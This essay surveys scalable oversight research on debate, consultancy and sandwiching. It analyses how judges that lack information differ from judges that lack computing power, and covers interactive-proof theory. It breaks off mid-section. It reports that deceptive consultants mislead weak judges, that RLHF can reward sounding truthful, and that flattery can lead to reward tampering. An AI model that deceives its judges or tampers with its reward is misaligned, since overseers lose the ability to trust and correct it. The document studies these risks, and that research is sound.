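# Verifiers That Lack Information and Verifiers That Lack Computing Power in Scalable Oversight Experiments

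## Scalable oversight and the protocols under test

Scalable oversight is the AI safety problem of supervising an AI system on tasks where people cannot reliably check its work themselves. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the aim as supervision, whether by labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance. Most proposals pair a strong system that people have no reason to trust with a weaker judge that they do trust, and set rules, called a protocol, for what passes between them. Theorists call the strong party the prover and the weak one the verifier. Experimenters mostly call the verifier the judge and name the prover after its job, calling it a debater, consultant, proposer or critic.

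### When judgements stop working as a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to shape a language model's behaviour. People score or rank the model's outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those scores. The language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. In a variant, another AI model supplies the scores. Either way, errors in the scores carry over into the language model's training.

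In an invented example, a councillor asks a model whether a ferry company may cancel its winter sailings without paying a penalty under its 200-page contract with the town. Clause 12 allows free cancellation when fuel passes a certain price, but a schedule near the end of the contract restricts that clause to the summer timetable, so the right answer is no. A model that answers yes and quotes clause 12 looks well informed, and a rater who has not found the schedule may well prefer it to a model that answers no. Trained on ratings of thousands of such questions, the model learns what raters find convincing. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) concludes more generally that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

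Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that approving a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one, because approval teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejection only withholds a reward. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that models that learn to exploit inaccurate training signals in simple ways, such as flattery, can go on to tamper with the mechanism that issues their reward.

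RLHF can train a model on tasks that raters cannot do themselves, as long as they can judge the results. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, separate tasks that a person can demonstrate, such as classifying an image, from tasks that a person can only judge, such as a robot's backflip. Scalable oversight concerns harder tasks, where a person cannot judge the answer even with an explanation because its flaw is too subtle. The usual remedy is to have AI systems help with the judging. This assumes that identifying or criticising an answer is easier than producing one, an assumption that Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, call fundamental to the approach.

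### One question under each protocol

In most of the experiments, each question has two candidate answers, one of which is right. For the ferry contract, they are "yes, the company may cancel freely" and "no, it may not". Under direct answering, the judge reads the question and both answers and picks one, with no prover involved.

*Consultancy* adds a single prover. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a comparison for debate, in the form now known as assigned consultancy, where the consultant must defend a randomly chosen answer. Suppose that answer is yes. The consultant, who has the contract, quotes clause 12. The judge asks whether anything else limits that clause, and the consultant, who wants to win, avoids the question by talking about fuel prices. The two alternate until the judge stops and states a probability for each answer. The interface highlighted verbatim quotations, which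 prevented a consultant from passing off an invented clause as a quotation but not from leaving out the schedule. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds and ran every question twice, once with the consultant defending each answer.

In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which side to argue. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) describes a version for training. An expert consultant picks an answer and writes a justification, and its reward is the probability that a non-expert judge then gives to that answer. On a new question, the trained consultant's choice is the final answer. If the best case for the correct answer would convince the judge more than the best case for the wrong one, a consultant that knows this and wants the reward will argue for the truth, even if it would rather deceive. One commenter on Roger's post objected that nothing guarantees the correct answer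 this advantage when only one side speaks. A consultant can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who hears only one of them may accept it.

In the original version of *debate*, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements before a human judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum. Experimenters usually assign the two answers beforehand. Here, Alice must defend yes and Bob no, and they write their opening statements without seeing each other's. Alice quotes clause 12, and Bob quotes the clause that sets the penalty. In the next round Bob produces the schedule, and Alice has to explain it away. The judge never reads the 200 pages, because the debaters have picked out the one line of argument that decides the answer. Debate depends on the central claim of Irving and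 colleagues' proposal, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

Michael and colleagues' version rewarded judges according to the score log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at 80% on the correct answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.42, while one who is certain of it after the first round scores 0. Each debater scored log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer. A consultant could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that judges saw equal amounts of argument per round under both protocols.

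Kenton and colleagues also test an *open debate*, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other must take the opposite side. They built the data for both open protocols entirely from their existing assigned runs, keeping those in which the assigned answer matched the one the same model gave when asked directly. The provers never chose a side, so the runs cannot show how a model would choose if its reward depended on the choice.

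In *proposer-critic debate*, the format of Elasky and colleagues, a proposer works out its own answer to the ferry question and argues for it, instead of being given one of two ready-made answers. A critic reads that answer and commits to agreeing or disagreeing. Both then speak for two rounds, simultaneously within each round, and neither may change position. The judge decides only whether the proposer's answer is correct. If the proposer wrote "yes", a competent critic disagrees and cites the schedule; if it wrote "no", the critic can simply agree. Neither debater is told to defend a false answer. The judge labels a single answer, whereas in two-answer debate it chooses between rivals, so scores from the two formats are not directly comparable.

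### Sandwiching

Researchers want these protocols for questions whose answers no human can check, so nobody can tell whether the judge answered those questions correctly. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed *sandwiching* as a way around this. The researcher picks a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then looks for a method that lets the less capable group reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. Cotra's examples include people who cannot code supervising a model that writes short programs, with software engineers as the reference, and people who know only one of two languages supervising a translation model. In the ferry case, the councillor is the non-expert, and the reference is a contract lawyer who has read every page. In the LessWrong comments on the post, Cotra endorsed the strict condition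 that no data from the experts may be used in training.

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work on the model until they are convinced it performs the task reliably, and experts examine the result only after that. In the outer loop, researchers improve the method and repeat the exercise. The goal is a method that succeeds on the first attempt without experts to correct it, because people overseeing a system stronger than any expert would be in that position. For their first experiment, the team relaxed the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using the answer key of an existing dataset in place of the experts.

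Later work used substitutes in other roles. Michael and colleagues recruited people, many of them from New York University's debate team, to play the strong AI system. Kenton and colleagues replaced the non-expert humans with weaker language models. This is cheaper and faster but leaves open whether people would judge the same arguments equally well. The three roles remain in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, pairs a user who cannot fully specify or verify a piece of software with an expert who only evaluates the outcome.

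In 2022 Bowman and colleagues justified simulating the weak overseer partly because no existing system broadly exceeded human abilities. That reason is weaker now that, according to Elasky and colleagues, models rival the best humans in domains where a program can check the answer. But researchers would need to simulate a weak overseer however good the models were, because scoring an experiment requires a known right answer, and whoever can supply that answer could have checked the model without any protocol. They therefore choose questions with known answers and ensure that the judge cannot reach those answers alone.

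### Baselines, and why assigned consultancy is a weak one

A judge's accuracy under a protocol is hard to interpret without knowing its accuracy without the protocol. The *direct-answer baseline* is the judge's accuracy when it answers alone, with only its own inputs. Khan and colleagues call this condition the naive judge, and Kenton and colleagues call it question answering without the article. The *full-information baseline* is the accuracy of the same judge, still alone, when it also receives everything the provers had. In the ferry example, the direct-answer baseline is the councillor's accuracy when guessing from general knowledge, and the full-information baseline is the councillor's accuracy when reading the contract.

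A judge that beats the direct-answer baseline has got something usable from the provers. Otherwise, the protocol has not improved accuracy. The direct-answer baseline also helps detect leaks, because a judge model that met the source text in training will score well without being shown it. Matching the full-information baseline would mean that the judge got as much from the exchange as it could have drawn from the source alone. For the judge to exceed that baseline, the arguments would have to help it reason about the material as well as find it. Kenton and colleagues say that strong evidence for debate would be a score clearly above the direct-answer baseline, and even equal to or above the full-information baseline. The two baselines differ only when the experimenter withholds information from the judge that the provers can see.

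Elasky and colleagues use "direct QA" for a model solving the task from scratch, which measures how hard the task is. Their closest equivalent to an unaided judge is instead a judge who sees the problem and the proposer's answer but no further argument for it.

Much of the early evidence for debate consists of wins over assigned consultancy, which is easier to beat than the judge working alone. Let *a* be the share of consultants with the right answer whom the judge believes, and *b* the share of consultants with the wrong answer whom the judge believes. Because each kind appears half the time, accuracy is ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*). A judge who believes everybody has *a* = *b* = 1 and scores 50%, however capable the consultant is. If a judge scores 65% alone, 55% after consultancy and 65% after debate, then debate has beaten consultancy by ten points without helping the judge. Kenton and colleagues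 concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

Under open consultancy, the two halves in the formula become *q*, the rate at which the consultant picks the right answer, and 1 − *q*, so accuracy is *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*). A judge who always believes the consultant now scores *q*. In Kenton and colleagues' tasks with a source article, *q* was 88%, so always agreeing is already hard to beat. It is also useless as oversight, because it rewards the consultant's mistakes along with its correct answers.

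Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, instructing the consultant to deceive the judge in half of the runs to represent deception that might arise unprompted in training. In a reply to Roger, one of the researchers behind those experiments added that the even split makes differences between protocols easier to measure. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can reach 90% accuracy by deferring to it, which makes those differences hard to see. Starting both protocols from 50% makes their accuracies comparable, and on this view open consultancy should be compared with open debate. Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a tool for debugging debate, but held that anyone asking how best to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best alternative available.

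Roger's position seems right for the practical question. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. In ordinary use, the model is not randomly assigned a false answer to defend. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also uses open consultancy for its experiments with judges, and notes further criticism of assigned consultancy as a benchmark. If debate beats assigned consultancy, that is still evidence that an opponent protects the judge from a misleading expert.

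### Prompted provers and trained provers

In an inference-only experiment, researchers prompt existing models to act as debaters, consultants or judges and measure the judge's accuracy, without training any model on the verdicts. In a training experiment, they use the verdicts to train the prover. Samuel Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023) describes how this works in debate. If the judge ends 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A receives a small positive reward and its opponent a small negative one, and reinforcement learning adjusts both. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters in this general way by having a model debate itself.

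Most of these protocols are meant for training models. Irving and colleagues expected that a model trained to win debates could afterwards state its answer without a debate. Kenton and colleagues note that the theoretical guarantees also assume provers trained to convergence on the judge's signal. Prompted models have had no such training. They have usually had RLHF, partly for honesty, which may make them poor at lying when their role requires it. Some inference-only studies approximate the effect of training with *best-of-N* sampling, in which the model writes several arguments (sixteen in Khan and colleagues' main runs) and the researchers keep the one that a scoring model rates most persuasive. This selects stronger arguments without changing the model. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Julian Michael said that experiments had shown supervisors becoming more accurate,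 but that the goal is to train more accurate models.

Each of these experiments, whether inference-only or trained, needs a judge who cannot reliably settle the question alone, so the researcher has to create that weakness. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested taking people who could do the task and either giving them too little time or withholding some relevant facts. Experimenters have since done both, and have also used less capable models as judges. The judge can lack information that the answer depends on, or can have all of it but lack the time or skill to work out the answer. A councillor judging a contract, for example, might never see it, or might get the whole contract and only five minutes to read it.

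## Two ways a verifier can fall short: missing information and missing computation

Suppose two councillors are asked about a ferry contract. One has never seen it, and the other has a copy but only five minutes to read it. They may answer equally badly, but they need different help. The councillor without a copy lacks information and would still be guessing after years of thought. The one with a copy lacks only computation, which here includes searching, reading and reasoning as well as arithmetic, so more time or a faster way to search would be enough.

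### Definitions

Let Y be the correct answer to a question, X_V all the information the verifier has, and X_P all the information the prover has. Each party's information includes the question, any documents it can consult and the facts it remembers. Shannon entropy, written H, measures uncertainty about an outcome in bits. With two possible answers, entropy is 1 bit if they are equally likely, about 0.47 bits if one has a 90% chance of being correct, and 0 if one is certain. The conditional entropy H(Y | X_V) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who has X_V and draws every conclusion that follows from it.

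An *informational asymmetry* exists when H(Y | X_V) > 0 and H(Y | X_P) < H(Y | X_V). This means that the verifier's inputs do not fully determine the answer, and the prover's inputs leave less uncertainty about it. The prover may still be uncertain. There is no informational asymmetry about tomorrow's coin toss, because neither party has inputs that help predict it.

A *computational asymmetry* exists when H(Y | X_V) = 0 but no procedure within the verifier's resources finds Y, while the prover has a procedure that does. The verifier's resources are its time, memory and skill (the methods it can carry out).

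Zero entropy means that the answer follows from the inputs, even if no one can work it out. Entropy also describes a range of possible questions rather than a single one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in Shannon's theory, something that is not random contains no information. The answer to one fixed sum therefore has zero entropy regardless of what anyone knows, so each example below stands for a set of similar questions that an experimenter could draw from.

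Theorists of scalable oversight have mostly studied missing computation. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the usual assumption that people's true preferences are a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) also says that work on debate and related protocols has largely concerned what a judge with fewer computational resources can verify. Many experimenters have instead withheld a text from the judge. Elasky and colleagues suspect that some of the gains in those experiments came from debaters retrieving evidence for the judge rather than from better verification.

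### Two tests

Two thought experiments tell the asymmetries apart. In the *handover test*, the verifier receives all of the prover's inputs but keeps its own limited resources. In the *thinking-time test*, the verifier keeps its own inputs but gets unlimited time and memory. Each test checks whether the verifier could then answer the question.

Suppose a prover looks at a coin and seals it in a box, and the verifier has to say which side is up. The verifier can learn the answer by opening the box, but not by thinking longer, even with unlimited computation. The asymmetry is therefore informational. If Y is the side facing up, and X_V and X_P are what the verifier and prover have observed, then H(Y | X_V) = 1 bit and H(Y | X_P) = 0.

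Factoring 8051 gives the opposite result. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school mathematics contest, around 1960, that allowed five minutes for the problem. He was sure that he could try every possible divisor up to the square root, about 90, in that time. But he spent a couple of minutes looking for a clever method, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The clever method was to write 8051 as a difference of squares, 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. Even without it, dividing by the primes in order reaches 83 on the 23rd attempt. A prover who only divides faster starts from the same number as the verifier, so giving the verifier the prover's inputs would not help, but giving it more time would.

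Pomerance writes that most mid-twentieth-century mathematics books largely ignored factoring big numbers because it was possible in principle and so seemed trivial. Entropy also leaves out the difficulty of factoring, because a number determines its factors. In 1970 it was barely possible to factor "hard" 20-digit numbers, but by 1994 researchers had used one of Pomerance's methods to factor a 129-digit number. The progress came from better algorithms and faster machines, not from new facts about the numbers. Whether a computational asymmetry exists therefore depends on the verifier's methods and equipment.

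A verifier that can multiply can check the claim that a number factors as 83 × 97. It cannot check the claim that a coin in a closed box shows heads unless somebody opens the box, because the claim reads the same whether it is true or false. Some computational problems have answers that are harder to check than a pair of factors, and the theory of interactive proofs studies what a verifier can establish by questioning a prover.

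Provided that the prover can answer the question, the tests have four possible outcomes:

| Does handover close the gap? | Does thinking time close it? | Example | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A coin in a sealed box | Informational |
| No | Yes | Factoring 8051, with a prover who divides faster | Computational |
| Yes | Yes | A coded message to which only the prover has the key | Computational |
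| No | No | A sealed box containing a huge number to factor | Informational at first, then computational |

With the coded message, the text determines the answer and the key is a shortcut to it. The thinking-time test decides the classification, because unlimited thinking succeeds exactly when H(Y | X_V) = 0. The handover test still shows that the problem is easy to remedy. With the huge number, opening the box removes the information gap but leaves the verifier with a factoring problem it cannot solve.

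### Information that a limited verifier can use

When the verifier lacks only computing power, Shannon's measure assigns zero information to every message, whether it is a complete proof or a blank page. The information that a message M adds about Y, for someone who already has X_V, is H(Y | X_V) − H(Y | X_V, M). The first entropy is zero, and the second can be neither negative nor larger than the first, so the difference is always zero.

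Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal reasoner with a limited one. They describe an observer by a set V of prediction rules, which here will be the rules that the verifier can carry out. Each rule f takes some input x, or no input at all (written ∅), and assigns a probability to every possible answer. The observer's uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V achieves:

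H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over rules f in V, of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

(Strictly, it is an infimum, since there may be no single best rule.) The *usable information* that X gives the observer about Y is the resulting fall in uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this formula gives Shannon's mutual information. Removing rules from V can raise the observer's uncertainty but cannot lower it.

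Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. Anyone with the public key and unlimited computing power can work out the plain text from the encrypted text, or the reverse, so the two carry the same Shannon information about anything a reader might want to predict from them. For a reader with ordinary language skills, however, the encrypted text has almost no usable information, and decryption creates it. Shannon information cannot increase in this way. Under the *data processing inequality*, no calculation on X can increase the information that X carries about Y. Usable information can increase because the observer could not have done the calculation.

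A prover's message can do the same for a verifier. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, which counts only what a variable adds to what the observer already has. For a message, this is H_V(Y | X_V) − H_V(Y | X_V, M), the same difference as before but with the limited verifier replacing the ideal one.

Suppose each question in an experiment gives a number like 8051, the product of a prime ending in 3 and a prime ending in 7, and asks whether the smaller prime ends in 3 or 7. If 3 and 7 are each correct half the time and the judge has no time to factor, its uncertainty is 1 bit. The message "83 × 97" reduces this to 0, because the judge can multiply the two numbers and see that the smaller one ends in 3. The message gives the judge 1 bit of usable information but no Shannon information. A dishonest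 prover who wants the judge to answer 7 might offer 87 × 93, but the judge would reject it because the product is 8091.

A message can even remove more bits of uncertainty than it contains. Finzi and colleagues define a *time-bounded entropy*, which limits the observer's running time instead of listing its rules. They apply it to pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. The string has only k bits of Shannon entropy, because the seed determines the whole string. But its time-bounded entropy is nearly n bits for any observer whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the seed. An observer who receives the seed can run the generator and reproduce the string, so the k-bit message removes almost n bits of uncertainty. The result assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

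These measures also split a limited verifier's uncertainty, H_V(Y | X_V), into one part for each asymmetry. The first part, H(Y | X_V), is missing information, which no amount of thinking could remove. The remainder is uncertainty that more computation would remove, and it is never negative because an ideal reasoner can use every rule that the verifier can. A judge would score 50% on both the coin and the question about the endings of the primes, but the 1 bit of uncertainty is all missing information for the coin and all missing computation for the primes.

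Experimenters can estimate the total. If a judge assigns probability *p* to the correct answer, the average of −log₂ *p* over many questions estimates its uncertainty under the rule it actually uses, which is at least H_V(Y | X_V). Michael and colleagues already rewarded their judges partly by log₂ *p*. To split the total, however, experimenters would need to know how well an ideal reasoner would do, which nobody can calculate for realistic questions. A judge's score before a debate therefore shows how uncertain it is, but not how much of that uncertainty comes from missing information and how much from missing computation.

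Usable information also measures the most that a judge could gain from a message, and the judge may gain less. Xu and colleagues assume that the observer applies the best rule available and may ignore the input, so an input never does harm on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the usable information of a single example can still be negative, when a model would have predicted better without the input. A judge who trusts a lying consultant has no guarantee of gaining even on average, because trusting everyone is not the best rule.

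### Hard cases

**Facts in a model's weights.** A language model stores facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so two models may be given the same question when only one has the answer stored. Kenton and colleagues say such cases have no informational asymmetry, because neither side has an article that the other lacks. The definitions above do class them as informational, because they count a stored fact as an input. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions of this kind, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded research into them. The human participants were told not to consult the internet, chatbots or books, and before any debate they were right about 48% of the time, close to chance. The asymmetry is informational because people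 can't work out what a government did by reasoning alone.

Facts that follow from other facts are harder to classify. Chemists look up the boiling point of a simple compound, but in principle it follows from the laws of physics. A verifier who knows those laws lacks only computation, although perhaps more of it than any computer could supply. A smaller model may also have stored a fact that it fails to recall when asked directly. If it recalls the fact after reasoning step by step, it had lacked computation.

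QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Some readers answered with unlimited time, and others had only 45 seconds with the document. Khan and colleagues kept the questions that every untimed reader got right and fewer than half of the timed readers did. If reading counts as computation, the timed readers faced a computational gap while they had the document, because more time with it would have closed the gap. Once the document was gone, they lacked the information in the pages they hadn't read, and more thinking could not recover it. The thinking-time test therefore gives a clear result only if we specify whether the verifier keeps the document. Khan and colleagues withheld the text from the judges in their debates, so they used questions selected for difficulty under time pressure to test verifiers that lacked information.

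In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave the stronger model a calculator for grade-school mathematics problems and withheld it from the judge. They treat tool use as a third dimension of asymmetry, alongside hidden information and differences between models. But a calculator supplies no facts about the problem, and a judge with enough time and paper could do the same calculations, so the asymmetry is computational. A web search or a thermometer would create an informational asymmetry, because it would give the stronger model new inputs. Tool use is therefore not a third kind of asymmetry in the sense used here, and each tool needs to be classified separately.

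**A cryptographic commitment.** A commitment scheme lets a sender fix a value now and reveal it later. In a typical scheme, the sender combines a bit, 0 or 1, with a long random string and publishes a scrambled result. To open the commitment, the sender reveals the bit and the string, and the receiver repeats the scrambling to check that the results match. The published result is like the sealed box with the coin, but which definition it meets depends on the scheme.

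In a *perfectly binding* scheme, each published result is compatible with only one bit. A receiver with unlimited time could find that bit by trying every string, so H(Y | X_V) = 0 and the asymmetry is computational. A 128-bit string has about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. In a *perfectly hiding* scheme, every published result is equally compatible with 0 and 1, so the asymmetry is informational, and the receiver still has a full bit of uncertainty even with unlimited time. The sender could open the commitment to the other bit, and is prevented only by the difficulty of finding a string that would do it. No scheme can be both perfectly binding and perfectly hiding.

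A receiver with ordinary computers would do no better than chance under either scheme, so for that receiver, a computational gap that would take longer than the age of the universe to close is no different from an informational one. The distinction matters when the sender opens the commitment. A valid opening under perfect binding proves what the bit was, however powerful the sender is, but under perfect hiding it proves this only if the sender lacks the computing power to cheat.

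A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. both let debaters reason in private and showed the judge only the finished arguments. If the question is a mathematics problem, the judge could in principle redo the hidden working, so hiding it withholds computation. If the model used the hidden text to recall a fact the judge does not know, the judge also lacks information.

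The classification changes again if the question is about the model itself, such as whether it believed the answer it defended. The hidden text may then be the best evidence, and the judge cannot work out what the model wrote from the mathematics problem alone, so the judge lacks information. A judge who had the model's weights, its prompt and the random numbers used in sampling could regenerate the text exactly, which would make the gap computational. Whether a judge lacks information or computation therefore depends on the question, even for the same pair of models.

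In theoretical work, the verifier usually has a description of the calculation but lacks the computing power to perform it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) makes this assumption and proposes, as future work, a verifier that lacks the description too. Such a verifier would represent people training an AI on a task they don't know how to do. If calculations that give different answers are all consistent with what the verifier has, then H(Y | X_V) > 0 and the verifier lacks information. If the verifier can state precisely what counts as a correct result, as it can for factoring, it doesn't need a description of the method and lacks only computing power.

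### What experimenters mean by capability

Khan and colleagues distinguish three ways to set up a debate experiment and recommend a baseline for each.

| Regime | Difference between debaters and judge | Example | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-asymmetric | The debaters are a stronger model | GPT-4-Turbo debaters and a GPT-3.5-Turbo judge | The judge model answering alone, with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning |
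| Information-asymmetric | The debaters have material that the judge lacks | GPT-4-Turbo in every role, but the judge cannot read the text | Consultancy |
| Symmetric | None | GPT-4-Turbo in every role, with the same material | GPT-4-Turbo answering alone, with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning |

The information-asymmetric regime matches the informational asymmetry defined above. The full-information baseline is in effect an experimental version of the handover test, because it gives the judge the text without changing the judge's abilities.

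In the symmetric regime, the debaters have no extra facts. They can still do useful computation for the judge by writing out reasoning it has not done, but they cannot supply a fact that none of the models has. When Khan and colleagues tried debate on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by specialists, they had the impression that the debaters lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive argument.

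The capability-asymmetric regime fits neither definition, because a stronger model usually both remembers more and reasons better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines the experimenters' term exactly. It gives each participant a capability score, assumes that participants with higher scores answer more accurately on their own, and calls the situation asymmetric if the judge scores below the better of two consultants. In a stricter version, the judge must score below both. Neither version depends on whether the judge is less accurate because of missing facts or weak reasoning.

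Two recent experiments both describe their settings as capability asymmetries, but their judges fall short in different ways. Elasky and colleagues tested models on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. In one pairing, the stronger model solved 62.5% alone and the judge 12.5%. Both saw the whole puzzle, and the benchmark's designers intend the examples to determine the answer, so the gap was mainly computational. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate before human judges. They chose questions with a simple structure that were hard only for people without specialist knowledge, so the gap was mainly informational. They say that MMLU and TruthfulQA, two question sets in Kenton and colleagues' tests "without information asymmetry", also depend mostly on retrieving information and checking facts.

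The term "capability gap" is also used when the judge lacks information. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes hiding a story from the judge as a way to "engineer the capability gap". Carro and colleagues include persuasiveness in capability, although a persuasive prover need not know or work out anything that the judge cannot. Its advantage lies in how the judge responds to arguments. Similarly, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that the framing of truthful evidence can change how a person interprets it, even when the verdict is right.

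Kenton and colleagues expect superhuman AI to surpass people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge together, and argue that experiments should ideally reproduce several of these differences. Carro and colleagues defend benchmark scores as a broad measure for the same reason. A gap that combines these differences may well resemble the future problem more closely, but it makes results harder to explain. If debate helps a weaker model answer MMLU questions, the debaters may have told it facts or corrected its reasoning, which are different kinds of help. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in comparing protocols, because it is unclear how to adjust for the amount of "information" or "intelligence" that each one gives the judge.

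Experimenters can partly separate the causes by running approximate versions of the two tests. Kenton and colleagues use GPQA both on its own and in a version where the debaters have an article that explains the answer. Giving that article to a judge that failed without it would show how much of the failure came from missing knowledge, while letting the judge reason for longer with no new material would show how much came from missing computation. Neither test fully isolates one cause, because the article also contains reasoning, and extra reasoning can help a model recall facts.

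A weaker judge model is worse both at answering the question and at evaluating the debaters' arguments. Khan and colleagues found no benefit from debate when GPT-4 argued before the less capable Claude 2, and suspected that the judge's poor deliberation was the bottleneck. Hiding a text from the judge makes the question harder without weakening the judge's reasoning, so experimenters can use the strongest available model as the judge.

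## What protocols can guarantee when the verifier lacks computing power

A judge who cannot factor 8051 in five minutes can still confirm in seconds that it equals 83 × 97 when given the factors. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need, describes how much this kind of help can achieve. It assumes that the verifier's inputs determine the answer, so its results apply to verifiers that lack computing power rather than information.

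### Proofs that are easy to check

Theorists usually model a weak verifier as an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, while trying every possibility typically takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer alone.

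The class NP contains the questions for which every yes answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. *Verification in ML* (Goldwasser, Kolli and Anand, 2026) gives the example of two graphs, or networks of points joined by lines. The prover claims that the graphs are the same network with different labels, and sends the relabelling as proof. The verifier checks that each pair of points is joined in both graphs or in neither, which takes about n² comparisons for n points.

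This proof system is *complete*, meaning an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and *sound*, meaning no message can convince the verifier of a false one. Soundness holds even if the prover is dishonest and has unlimited computing power.

It is less obvious how to prove that two graphs are different. The direct method is to rule out every relabelling, and a graph with 20 points has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them.

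### Proofs by questioning

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) proposed a kind of proof in which the verifier asks questions and tolerates a tiny chance of error. In a standard example, the prover claims that two graphs differ by more than their labels. The verifier secretly picks one at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it picked. If the graphs differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The method works because the verifier knows its own random choice and the prover doesn't.

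The class IP contains every problem that a polynomial-time verifier can settle by questioning one prover in this way. An honest prover must convince the verifier of a true claim at least two-thirds of the time, and no prover may convince it of a false claim more than one-third of the time. Repeating the protocol and taking the majority result makes both kinds of error arbitrarily rare.

IP equals PSPACE, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. Such an algorithm can reuse its memory, so it may run for an exponential number of steps. PSPACE contains all of NP. It also includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and counting an exponentially large collection of objects that are easy to check one by one.

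Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE using algebraic methods that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had developed. These methods turn logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The arithmetic formulas agree with ordinary logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers.

Suppose a prover claims that "x or y" is true for three of the four combinations of x and y. The formula x + y − xy equals 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false. The prover adds the formula's values at y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the verifier the result, x + (x + 1 − x) = x + 1. The verifier confirms that this gives 1 when x = 0 and 2 when x = 1, a total of 3. It then picks a random value for x, say 5, and evaluates the original formula. The formula gives 5 for y = 0 and 1 for y = 1, and their sum matches 5 + 1.

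A prover who claimed that all four combinations satisfy the formula would have to send a different straight line, such as the constant 2. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so if the verifier picks at random from 101 numbers (using arithmetic that wraps round at 101), the false claim has at most a 1 in 101 chance of going undetected. For formulas with many variables, the verifier replaces the variables with random numbers one at a time and evaluates the whole formula only once, at the end.

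### Why two competing provers reach PSPACE

Irving and colleagues proved that debate also lets a polynomial-time judge settle every PSPACE question. Their proof uses the standard result that every PSPACE question has an equivalent formula in which "there is" and "for every" alternate, and it requires no algebra or randomness.

Alice argues that the formula is true and chooses values for the variables that follow "there is". Bob argues that it is false and chooses values for the variables that follow "for every". They choose in the order the variables appear, and the judge then puts the values into the formula and computes the result.

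Let x and y each be 0 or 1, so that the judge only has to compare two digits. In "for every y there is an x equal to y", Bob chooses y first, and Alice wins by copying him, so the statement is true. In "there is an x equal to every y", Alice chooses x first, and Bob wins by choosing the other value, so the statement is false.

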